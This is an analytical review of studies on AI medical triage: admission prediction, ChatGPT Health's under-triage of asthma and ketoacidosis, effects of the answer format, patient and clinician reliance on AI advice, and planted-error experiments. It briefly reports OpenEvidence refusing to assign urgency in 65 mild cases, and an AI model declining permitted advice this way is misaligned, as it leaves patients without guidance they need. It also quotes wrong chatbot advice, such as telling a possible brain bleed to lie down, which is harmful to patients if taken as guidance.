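The largest direct comparison comes from six Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. For two months in 2024, triage nurses recorded whether they expected the hospital to admit each patient. Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) compared these predictions with those of a model trained on about 1.8 million earlier visits, in *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*. Across 46,912 visits, the model was right 85.4% of the time and the nurses 81.6%.

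The hospitals admitted about 20% of these patients, so a rule that never predicted admission would have been right about 80% of the time. The two kinds of error are more informative than the accuracy figures. The published rates imply roughly the following.

| Per 1,000 patients | Nurses | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted, as predicted | 127 | 139 |
| Admitted, not predicted | 69 | 57 |
| Not admitted, but predicted | 115 | 90 |
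| Not admitted, as predicted | 689 | 714 |

The model did better than the nurses in both directions, so it wasn't just more or less cautious than they were. But its inputs included the triage level the nurse had just assigned and the notes the nurse had just written, and the level was one of its three strongest single predictors. The comparison is therefore between a nurse's quick yes or no and a model that uses the nurse's full assessment and the patient's history.

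This may also be why combining the nurse's and the model's predictions brought no gain. Accuracy was 86.2% for the two combined and 86.7% for the model alone, both at a stricter cutoff than in the main comparison. The method of combining them was also crude. Nover and colleagues predicted admission if more than half of the votes favoured it. If the nurse and the model had one vote each, both had to predict admission, so the nurse could overrule the model when it predicted admission but could not add an admission it had missed. With a better method, the nurse's prediction might still improve accuracy.

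Admission is also a poor stand-in for urgency. The hospitals admitted only 65% of patients at level 1 and 39% of those at level 2. The model could help a hospital plan its beds, but its accuracy doesn't show whether it would correctly identify who should be seen first.

In *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department*, Alomari, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) tested the acuity levels ChatGPT assigned to 138 patients at a hospital in Riyadh. ChatGPT, using the now old GPT-4, gave the same level as the emergency physician in 85.6% of cases. A senior consultant then reviewed 21 cases, agreeing with the physician in 13 and with ChatGPT in nine (the physician and ChatGPT had apparently agreed on one of them). ChatGPT put four patients at level 1, and the consultant moved all four down to level 2. Nobody reviewed the other 117 cases, so any mistake the physician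 and ChatGPT shared would have counted as agreement.

Rates from family practice are also hard to compare. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2026), a systematic review, gives under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates from 8% to 29%. The study that found the 2% rate defined under-triage more strictly, counting only cases with potential for harm, which may explain much of the gap. None of the reviewed studies reported a serious injury caused by the software.

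### The ChatGPT Health test

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The team, led from Mount Sinai, began testing the health chatbot two days after OpenAI launched it on January 7, 2026.

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and the other adding measurements such as vital signs and blood results. They ran each of the 60 vignettes 16 times, varying the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had commented on the symptoms, and whether care was hard to reach. They prompted the chatbot to use only the information in the message, choose one of four letters and ask no questions. Three physicians on the team used clinical guidelines to set the right answers. Half of the vignettes had one right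 answer, and the results below are for that half. The other half, the "edge cases", had two acceptable neighbouring answers.

| Right answer | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

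Even here, over-triage was the more common error, with 119 responses too urgent and 43 not urgent enough. Measurements greatly reduced over-triage in the mildest cases. Among people who could have stayed at home, the chatbot sent 95% to a doctor or a hospital when it had no measurements and 34% when it had them.

The 52% is 33 of 64 responses to only four vignettes about two illnesses. One is an asthma attack in a 36-year-old who has wheezed for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, carbon dioxide in the blood is slightly raised. Breathing that hard should lower it, so the raised level suggests that the patient is tiring. ChatGPT Health recommended care within 24–48 hours in 28 of 32 runs, often noting that the patient could still speak in full sentences. The other illness is diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acids build up in the blood. The chatbot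 under-triaged it in 5 of 32 runs, all in the version with blood results.

One of the journal's peer reviewers pointed out that the 16 variations hardly changed the answers, so the chatbot hadn't really faced 960 separate tests. By the same reasoning, the 64 emergency responses amount to little more than four questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested the chatbot on stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, and it sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 runs. Pooling the two sets gives an under-triage rate of 17%, but this is no truer than 52% because the rate depends on which illnesses are included. The useful finding is that the chatbot recognised textbook emergencies but failed on one that was still developing.

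When family or friends played down the symptoms, the chatbot's recommendations shifted only in edge cases, where such remarks raised the share of shifted answers from 3.3% to 13.3%. Ramaswamy and colleagues report this effect in their abstract as an odds ratio of 11.7. Of the 40 shifted answers, 21 moved towards less urgent care. Only 18 of all 480 edge-case answers fell outside the range that the physicians accepted, so at least 22 of the 40 shifted answers were still acceptable. In clear cases that needed care within 48 hours or sooner, the chatbot under-triaged slightly less often when relatives had commented (13.4% against 17.9%), but this difference could be due to chance.

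A less publicised but possibly more worrying result is that ChatGPT Health's crisis message for users who mention suicide appeared with no sensible pattern. It appeared in 41 of 224 runs of vignettes about suicidal thoughts. For a patient who had thought of a method, it appeared in all 16 runs that left out laboratory results and in none of the 16 that included them.

### Does the answer format create the errors?

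Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) objected in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that people don't consult chatbots through multiple-choice exams. They gave the same 60 vignettes, in their basic variant, to six leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could not include ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in Australia. They varied the wording of the question and the form of the answer. Two of the six models also served as judges, converting free-text answers into letters. The table gives the results for the four emergency vignettes.

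| System | Wording of the question | Form of the answer | Responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, all 16 variants | Original | Letter | 64 | 51.6% |
| ChatGPT Health, basic variant | Original | Letter | 4 | 25% |
| Six models | Original | Letter | 48 | 16.7% |
| Six models | Original, without answer instructions | Free text | 24 | 35.4% |
| Six models | Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 48 | 50.0% |
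| Six models | Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 48 | 20.8% |

The most natural format therefore produced almost the same rate as the original study, which suggests that ordinary conversation does not make the problem disappear. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued in an earlier version of their paper that natural wording "rescues" triage, but they now withdraw this as a general claim.

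They argue that most of the 50% was sound advice that scored badly. All of these answers were rated level C. For ketoacidosis without blood results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she couldn't take them. For asthma without measurements, they advised being seen within hours at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department. The scale has nothing between "now" and "24–48 hours", so the AI judges had to rate "today" as "24–48 hours".

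This defence is convincing for ketoacidosis, because a patient who follows all of the advice will soon end up in the emergency department, with or without a meter. But someone who stops reading at "get seen today" may wait until the evening. The defence is weaker for asthma, because the models also under-triaged the symptoms-only version in most runs when they had to give a letter. For asthma, the defence depends on whether the official answer is right. A physician on Fraile Navarro's team, who labelled a sample of answers without seeing the scores, didn't think the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department at once. If the physician is right, most of the original 33 errors are in doubt, since 28 of them concern asthma.

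The answer format can also have the opposite effect. In a separate experiment with an asthma case that the team wrote, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. GPT-5.2 recommended it in 4 runs with the letter format and all 25 with free answers. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. So no standard correction can turn a multiple-choice result into an estimate of what users would see.

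Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health itself, and for a worsening asthma attack it chose the option to wait a day or two. But they can't say how often it misses emergencies in general, or what it would advise in a conversation. Fraile Navarro's team showed that the measured error rate depends on the format, but not how ChatGPT Health would have done in free text. They also can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored, because the models wrote a new answer for each format.

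Neither team let the conversation continue. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their vignettes are unusually clear and complete, so real users, who leave things out, are unlikely to get better advice. But real users can also answer questions. In Fraile Navarro's free-text test, the model asked the patient a question in 37% of answers, and in 60% it made the urgency depend on information it didn't have. It is still unknown whether real conversations go better or worse than the vignettes.

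A Japanese test is a more extreme example of how scoring can mislead. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, asked gpt-4o-mini, a small older model, to fill in separate fields for what to do and when to do it. In urgent cases, the model almost always recommended too mild an action, such as self-care for a swollen face with throat discomfort, but its answer in the timing field was often to act immediately. Harada had instructed the model to behave as a layperson rather than a clinician, so its answers may be a fair imitation of what an untrained person would do rather than the advice it would give one.

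### Fewer missed emergencies, more false alarms

Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, gave OpenEvidence the 960 prompts from the ChatGPT Health test. OpenEvidence is a tool for physicians that looks up medical literature before answering. Two of the team had also worked on the ChatGPT Health test. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, all in the versions without measurements, and remarks from relatives made no difference. It over-triaged 68.0% of the people who could have stayed at home, slightly more than ChatGPT Health did.

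It also declined to give a level in 65 cases, all mild and described by symptoms alone. Jia and colleagues exclude these refusals from the 71.3% accuracy they report for clear cases. If a refusal counts as a wrong answer, accuracy drops to about 67%, almost the same as ChatGPT Health's 66%, though the two systems differed in which patients they got wrong. Refusing may be reasonable when there is little information, but the patient or doctor still has to decide what to do.

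*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbots on 112 vignettes, including cases of suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders. An AI model wrote the vignettes to fit one of four levels of urgency, and a psychiatrist checked them. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), each time advising care within 24–48 hours. Of their 786 errors, 763 were over-triage. They were least accurate for patients who needed an assessment within a week, whose urgency they judged correctly only 20% of the time.

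The chatbots largely agreed on which cases were more urgent, but differed mainly in where they drew the line between urgency levels. Those that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more, the same trade-off as with TriageGO's cutoffs. When Weilnhammer and colleagues shifted each chatbot's cutoffs after the fact, accuracy improved and the chatbots caught just as many emergencies, even when another AI model had rewritten the patients' messages. The researchers didn't test the new cutoffs on new cases.

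The answer format made little difference here. The chatbots recognised 96.2% of emergencies when they gave a one-sentence recommendation without being shown the four levels, and 94.4% when they were shown them. So free text probably doesn't always lower the score, though it did for asthma and ketoacidosis.

All 23 missed emergencies came with high stated confidence, but so did 95.6% of all the chatbots' answers. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, there would still be about a one in three chance that all 23 errors carried a high rating. Because nearly every answer was rated high, a user can't use the rating to decide which answers to check. ChatGPT Health's confidence percentages were no better. They averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and for any given vignette they didn't predict which answers were correct.

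These rates are for chatbots from early 2026 or before, and newer models may have different cutoffs. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared four pairs of older and newer models, each pair from the same family, and found that the newer models were not consistently better at recognising emergencies.

### When the machine and the doctors disagree

These error rates all depend on a reference standard, and each kind of standard has a weakness. Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, name death soon after the visit and admission to intensive care as common choices. These outcomes are indisputable, but prompt treatment can prevent them, as with the allergic patient who gets adrenaline and goes home the same day.

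A panel of clinicians avoids this problem, but its members disagree. Fifty clinicians rated the psychiatric vignettes, and two clinicians rating the same case chose the same level only 63% of the time. Weilnhammer and colleagues therefore also scored the chatbots on the cases that at least 75% of raters called emergencies. The share of missed emergencies rose from 5.5% to 8.1%, although the chatbots' answers hadn't changed.

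Remote monitoring, in which patients send in readings from devices at home, shows how much can turn on this. Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026), in *From Days to Minutes*, tested an AI agent called Sentinel on 500 readings of blood pressure, blood oxygen and weight. The agent could search the patient's record before choosing one of four levels, from "not an issue" to "emergency". Three of six clinicians rated each reading, and the majority view served as the standard. By that standard, the agent caught 23 of 24 emergencies, over-triaged 105 of 467 readings and under-triaged 38. (The other 33 readings had no majority.)

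The clinicians' ratings, which served as the standard, were inconsistent. Pairs of clinicians agreed on 59.7% of readings, and all three agreed on 42.8%. Clinicians who rated the same reading again matched their earlier answer only about three-quarters of the time. The agent agreed with the average clinician slightly more often than the clinicians agreed with each other.

Kim and colleagues then asked two physicians to re-examine the 17 readings that the agent had rated at least two levels above the majority. One was the weight of an 87-year-old woman with swollen legs who had recently been in hospital twice and had left the day before. She had gained more than 3 kg in about two days, a sign that she was retaining fluid. The majority had rated the reading "not an issue", and the agent had rated it "urgent". One physician agreed with the agent, and the other called it an emergency. The agent's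 apparent over-triage in this case was almost certainly a mistake by the panel.

The overall result is less clear than Kim and colleagues suggest. One physician rated the agent's decision fully justified in 7 of the 17 cases, and the other in 11. The reported validation rates of 88% and 94% are higher because they include cases rated "debatable", in which the physician chose a level above the majority's but still thought the agent's level was too high.

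The physicians could also see the agent's answer and reasoning before giving their own answers, which probably drew them towards the agent's. All of the researchers work for AnsibleHealth, which developed the agent. No physician re-examined the 38 readings that the agent had supposedly under-triaged, or those where it agreed with the majority, so the review could only improve the agent's record. Even so, after discussion, the two physicians agreed that just 11 of the 105 over-triaged cases were justified, and removing these lowers the over-triage rate only from 22.5% to 20.1%.

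## What do patients do when the advice is wrong?

Patients who consult an AI system can reach a wrong decision by following wrong advice, ignoring right advice, or giving the system too little information to get good advice. For example, a woman whose terrible headache came on within seconds may have bleeding in her brain and should go to hospital. If she was about to call an ambulance but lies down instead because of a chatbot's advice, she has relied on it too much. If she dismisses its advice to go because she decides it's only a migraine, she has relied on it too little. She may also mention a bad headache without saying how suddenly it began, and get advice that suits most people with headaches but not her.

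A chatbot with better medical knowledge would be less likely to tell her to lie down. But it wouldn't change her belief that she has a migraine, and it could do little about a detail she never mentioned unless it asked.

### Judging the same case twice

In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how advice changes the self-triage decisions of 600 laypeople in Germany. Each participant read one of 27 descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care, and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to see either an answer from ChatGPT or the results screen of Ada, a symptom checker that had done well in earlier tests. Participants then chose again and received a bonus of six euro cents if their final answer was right.

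The table gives the published results. The counts in the second and third rows follow from the published percentages.

| | Ada | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 301 | 299 |
| Right before the advice | 160 (53.2%) | 164 (54.8%) |
| Right after the advice | 194 (64.5%) | 162 (54.2%) |
| First right, then wrongly advised | 29 | 36 |
| – kept the right answer | 21 (72%) | 22 (61%) |
| – gave it up (overreliance) | 8 (28%) | 14 (39%) |
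| First wrong, then rightly advised | 170 | 52 |
| – changed to the right answer | 63 (37%) | 38 (73%, printed as 57%) |
| – did not (under-reliance) | 107 (63%) | 14 (27%) |

The overreliance rates are based on only 29 participants for Ada and 36 for ChatGPT, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 46% for Ada and from 25% to 55% for ChatGPT. Kopka and colleagues write that people ignored wrong advice especially often when it came from ChatGPT. But participants who were right at first ignored ChatGPT's wrong advice less often than Ada's, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

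More seriously, the under-reliance rates conflict with the study's own totals. Only 141 people in the Ada group were wrong at first, so 170 can't have been wrong and then correctly advised. The count of 63 people who switched to the right answer is also impossible. Right answers in that group rose by 34, so another 29 people would have had to abandon a right answer. That makes 92 changes, but only 80 people changed their answer. The same check rules out the 38 for ChatGPT, where only 50 people changed their answer.

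The totals allow a rough estimate of under-reliance, the share of people who kept a wrong answer after getting correct advice. If at least 8 people gave up a right answer after seeing Ada's advice, between 42 and 57 must have moved from wrong to right. For ChatGPT, the range is 12 to 24. In an earlier test, Ada was right about 19 of the 27 cases. If that held here and the cases were spread evenly, about 81 people were wrong at first and then got correct advice from Ada, and between 30% and 48% of them kept their wrong answer. For ChatGPT, if the published count of 52 such people is correct, the rate was between 54% and 77%.

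Underreliance was probably at least as common as overreliance, and with Ada it left more people with a wrong answer. Between 24 and 39 participants kept a wrong answer that Ada would have corrected, while 8 gave up a right answer because of Ada's advice. Having to commit to an answer before seeing the advice may have made participants less willing to change their minds than someone who opens an app with no firm opinion.

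Ada's benefit came almost entirely from mild cases. The published percentages imply that, of 122 people who read a case suited to self-care, 16 chose self-care before the advice and 45 after it. With ChatGPT, the number choosing self-care fell from 20 of 123 to 10. So at least ten of the people who gave up a right answer in the ChatGPT group had correctly planned to stay at home but now planned to seek care they didn't need. Kopka and Feufel found in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* (2026) that ChatGPT models up to GPT-5.2 still have this bias toward unnecessary care when tested alone.

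Only 22 people in each group read about an emergency. Their correct answers rose from 14 to 18 with Ada and from 15 to 20 with ChatGPT, but either increase could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about unnecessary visits. It can't show how often a person with a real emergency would accept false reassurance, which is the more dangerous form of overreliance.

Interviews with 24 other people, who used the systems while thinking aloud, suggest how ChatGPT leads people to seek care. One participant was fairly sure that a case wasn't urgent, but ChatGPT listed the worst diagnoses first. The participant would still have ruled those out, but found the answer confusing. Others in this position decided to see a doctor quickly because they couldn't reconcile ChatGPT's answer with their own judgement. They left the decision to the doctor rather than fully accepting or rejecting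 the advice. This is usually safe for the patient but costly for the health service.

### An app that always disagreed

An earlier experiment found far more deference. In *Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids* (Kopka, 2022), 494 Americans read about a 33-year-old man with itchy, scaly skin between his toes and decided whether he needed a doctor. A mock app then contradicted every participant's decision. The man had athlete's foot, for which self-care is enough, so the app gave wrong advice to everyone who had decided correctly.

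Of the 307 people who first chose self-care, 235 (76.5%) switched after the app suggested psoriasis and told them to see a professional. This rate is two to three times the overreliance rate for Ada or ChatGPT. Of the 34 participants who said they were 100% certain, whether or not they were right, 19 changed their minds.

People were just as willing to switch from seeing a doctor to self-care as the other way round. Of the 187 who first wanted the man to see a doctor, 149 (79.7%) accepted the app's advice that he could look after himself. The case itself is therefore a likelier explanation for the switching than caution, even though a doctor's visit for athlete's foot does no harm. Kopka and the other researchers chose the case because people in a pretest had split about evenly on it, and a person with no strong reason for either answer loses little by deferring to the app. The 27 cases in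 the later experiment probably included many on which people had firmer views. People also had only two answers to choose from, so anyone who doubted their first answer could only switch to the one the app recommended.

Both experiments measured what people said they would do about someone else's symptoms. Real users seem to be harder to persuade. Kopka cites Meyer and colleagues' finding that only a minority of people went to the emergency department when a symptom checker advised it, and Miller and colleagues' finding that most patients who used a checker in a clinic's waiting room stuck to their own assessment. The patients in the waiting room were already at the clinic, so they had less reason to reconsider. But someone who ignores advice to go to an emergency department may be making the most serious under-reliance error, and we would not expect most people to do so based on either vignette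 experiment.

### Can people recognise bad advice?

Deferring to AI is less of a problem if people do it only when the AI is right. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether laypeople can tell accurate AI answers from inaccurate ones. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3, a now very old model, answer them too. Four physicians rated the AI's answers for accuracy. The researchers then showed each participant ten answers from a set of 30 by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers.

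In one experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance. In another, 96 people judged the answers without knowing the source.

| | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
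| Would then seek medical attention (1–5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

People accepted 87% of the poor answers as valid. They were slightly more doubtful about these than about the good ones, but their willingness to follow the advice differed by only 0.15 points, which would protect very few patients. The differences in willingness between the three kinds of answer were small enough to be due to chance.

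Shekar and colleagues conclude that people trust inaccurate AI advice too much and may act on harmful advice. The first claim is well supported, but the "low accuracy" label is broad. It applied even when three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said yes, so some of the 30 answers were doubtful rather than wrong, and a layperson could reasonably have called them valid. The comparison with doctors is also less alarming than it sounds, because six other physicians who rated the answers without knowing who had written them found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's and the doctors'. Physicians who knew the source gave the AI's answers lower ratings.

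Few of the questions resemble triage. One person asked how to tape his fingers for football. A parent's question about when to worry about a three-month-old's cough is closer, and a parent might notice an error in an answer about their own child that they would miss in one about somebody else's. Participants in the study were not reading about their own symptoms or their own child, and they couldn't ask the AI any questions.

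### What gets lost in conversation

In all of these experiments, the researchers described the case to the machine or wrote its answer themselves, but patients have to describe the case on their own. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested what happens when people do this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). They gave 1,298 people in Britain one or two of ten medical scenarios and asked them which of five services the patient needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and which conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would use at home, mostly search engines and the NHS website. Each group gave 600 answers.

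The researchers also put the full scenarios directly to the models, without any participants.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
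| Participant chooses the right service | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

Talking to a chatbot brought these people no benefit over using a search engine. They chose a service about as well as the control group but were worse at naming conditions. The control group had 1.76 times their odds of getting one right.

The share of cases in which a relevant condition was identified fell by about 26 percentage points when the model worked through a conversation instead of alone, mainly because it no longer had all the facts. It fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's answer, even though the model had already mentioned a relevant condition in those cases. The models named 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were right. Participants listed 1.33, of which 39% were right, so they were only slightly better than the models at separating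 good suggestions from bad ones. Some of the second drop would have occurred anyway, because a shorter list is less likely to contain a right answer.

For triage, choosing the right service matters more than naming the disease, and the gap between the models alone and their users was smaller for that choice. The models alone were right only 56.3% of the time on average, so a participant who gave a model every relevant detail and followed all its advice would still have gone to the wrong place in more than four cases out of ten. With Llama 3, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. The study is strong evidence that people and chatbots communicate badly, but weaker evidence that the chatbots had good triage advice to give.

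To see where information was lost, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of what the model needed. In seven of those 16, the user added symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked. In the other nine, the user apparently never did. One participant, playing a patient with gallstones, didn't mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Patients can't be expected to know that these details would point to the gallbladder, which is why doctors ask about them.

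Some users steered the model towards one explanation by asking closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be due to stress. One user appears to have held back a symptom so that they could later test the model's suggestions against it.

The models also made mistakes. One gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. Another recommended a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation. In two conversations, the model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail.

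In two conversations about a bleed around the brain, participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only the second participant had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is the classic sign of such a bleed. The missing detail may explain the difference. The advice to lie down was still wrong, because these symptoms can also mean meningitis, and a competent triage nurse would have sent both patients to hospital.

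The share of conversations with missing information could be higher or lower among real patients than among the participants, who worked from written scenarios. Participants had to pick the important facts out of a page that also described the patient's studies and habits, while a real patient already knows where it hurts. But real patients may be frightened or in pain, and they don't have a written summary of their symptoms.

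### Would newer models do better?

Participants in the study used the three models between August and October 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) rates how well the models communicated in 12 of the same conversations, but it adds no new participants or models. Other researchers have tested newer models without users. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) compared 22 ChatGPT models in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* and found no overall improvement with newer ones.

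Tests without real users are a poor guide to how a model will perform with them. Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model that played the patient, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants. They also struggled with different scenarios than people did. A newer model could narrow the gap by asking users for missing details, or it could have better medical knowledge but still work from incomplete information.

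More conversation may not be enough. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports a test in which six models received a triage conversation in stages and could either choose an Emergency Severity Index level or wait. The models chose a level earlier than expert clinicians and did worse. They picked up later details but used them poorly, and their choices stayed close to what the first complaint had suggested. All six under-triaged the most urgent cases at every stage. A patient who remembers halfway through to say that her headache was sudden may therefore benefit less from adding that detail than she should.

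People seem willing to answer questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) compared a prototype that answered at once with one that first asked clarifying questions for four turns. Of the 10 participants, 8 preferred the second prototype, and all 10 answered at least some of its questions. The sample was small, and the participants' preference doesn't prove that the advice improved.

### Human-like machines and robots

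The picture shown next to the advice made no detectable difference to how many people followed it in the athlete's foot experiment. Participants each saw a photograph of a doctor, an AI icon or a company logo, and the shares who followed the advice were 79.4%, 76.4% and 77.5%. A photograph is a weak imitation of a person, though, and patients might still forgive more errors, or notice fewer, if the machine seems human. One person Kopka and colleagues interviewed trusted ChatGPT because its direct, personal answers felt like talking to somebody real.

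Work outside medicine suggests that a human appearance may matter most after a machine starts to fail. In experiments by de Visser and colleagues, which Kopka summarises, trust dropped as a system became less reliable, but more slowly when the system looked human. Patients might likewise trust a human-looking robot in a clinic for longer after its first mistakes, but this is a guess, because the experiments used on-screen interfaces.

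The DAISY pilot in Scarborough can't test that guess, because the robot reports to clinicians and so gives patients no wrong advice to follow or refuse. Patients can still give the robot too little information if they misunderstand a question or choose the symptom on the screen that is closest to their own.

### Patients who stay at home

A hospital can learn of a chatbot's mistake only if the patient comes in and somebody finds out what the chatbot recommended. Suppose 100 people who need hospital care consult a chatbot, and it wrongly tells 20 of them to stay at home. If 15 follow that advice and 5 come in anyway, the hospital sees 85 people, only 5 of whom had wrong advice. The hospital would then estimate the chatbot's error rate from its own patients as about 6% instead of 20%.

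Some of the other 15 will recover by luck. Some will get worse and go to a different hospital, or arrive two days later. The nurse will write down their symptoms but have no particular reason to ask about an app. One may die at home, with the conversation still on her phone. In each case, the advice and the outcome are recorded separately, if anyone records them at all.

Unnecessary visits are much easier to detect than missed emergencies, because when the app sends a patient in needlessly, the hospital records a normal examination. A developer who adjusted an app using hospital records would find many of its false alarms but few of its missed emergencies, and might then make it less cautious.

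Hospital studies also miss what happens when patients follow a symptom checker's advice to stay home. In *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center*, Meer, Rahm and colleagues (2024) had 2,543 patients at a Swiss hospital enter their symptoms into a checker called SMASS. The first author is chief executive of the company that makes it. The patients didn't see the checker's recommendations, which would have told 77 of them to look after themselves at home. Because those 77 were already at the hospital, they received care and the hospital wrote discharge reports. If they had used the checker at home and followed its advice, there would have been no discharge reports for the study to examine.

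By majority vote, physicians judged that the checker's advice had probably endangered 4 of the 2,543 patients, but they were not unanimous about any of them. They read discharge reports for only the 50 patients whom three other physicians had already rated as under-triaged. In that first round of ratings, the physicians saw only the checker's summary of each patient's answers. If a patient had left out the crucial symptom, it was missing from the summary too, and the physicians would probably have agreed with the checker. The method can therefore catch bad advice based on good information, but it tends to miss errors caused by missing information, which were common in the conversations Bean and colleagues read.

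Winn and colleagues, whose work Kopka and colleagues discuss, followed users outside hospital and found that people considered their symptoms less urgent after using a symptom checker. The researchers couldn't revisit the cases to check whether those people were right to feel reassured.

The company that runs a chatbot can usually see the conversation but not what happened afterward. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a study of everyday AI use rather than medical advice, collected both people's chats and their later notes on how things had turned out. In one case, the conversation looked productive and the user rated it positively, and only the later note showed that it had failed. Similarly, if a patient thanked a chatbot for its reassurance, the log would not show whether her condition later worsened.

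## What do clinicians do when the advice is wrong?

In experiments, doctors and nurses follow a lot of wrong advice and reject some correct advice, even though their medical knowledge and ability to examine people should make them harder to mislead than patients. Nearly all of this evidence comes from doctors working on written cases or scans, so it is only a rough guide to how triage nurses respond.

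### When following the advice makes sense

It can be sensible to follow advice without checking it. Suppose a nurse only has to decide whether each patient is urgent. Working alone, the nurse would judge 80 of 100 patients correctly. The software judges 90 correctly, and its errors are unrelated to the nurse's. The two will disagree on 26 patients, and the software will be right on 18 of them. A nurse who can't tell those 18 from the other 8 does best to follow the software every time.

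This nurse accepts all ten of the software's errors. In eight of them, the nurse's own judgement would have been better, so those eight count as overreliance. But accepting the software's advice also prevented 18 errors.

To do better than the software, the nurse has to pick out some of those eight patients. That takes time, and usually information the model lacks, such as the patient's grey face or the way he is holding his chest. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that triage nurses have three to five minutes per patient. If a second look takes one minute and 60 people arrive during a shift, checking every recommendation takes an hour, while the queue grows.

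Accepting wrong advice is automation bias when the nurse skips a check they had time for, or notices a sign that contradicts the advice but enters the recommended triage level anyway. Researchers can rarely tell from a single decision which of these happened, if either did, so they plant errors in the advice that a competent clinician could catch and measure how much accuracy falls.

### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

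*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., *NEJM AI*, 2026) tested how 44 physicians in Pakistan used diagnostic advice from a chatbot. All had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult or ignore a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o, now an old model), and they could also use conventional references.

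Half of the physicians, chosen at random, got ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians, who didn't know which group an answer came from, scored each answer on its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians scored an average of 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with advice containing planted errors, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the planted errors.

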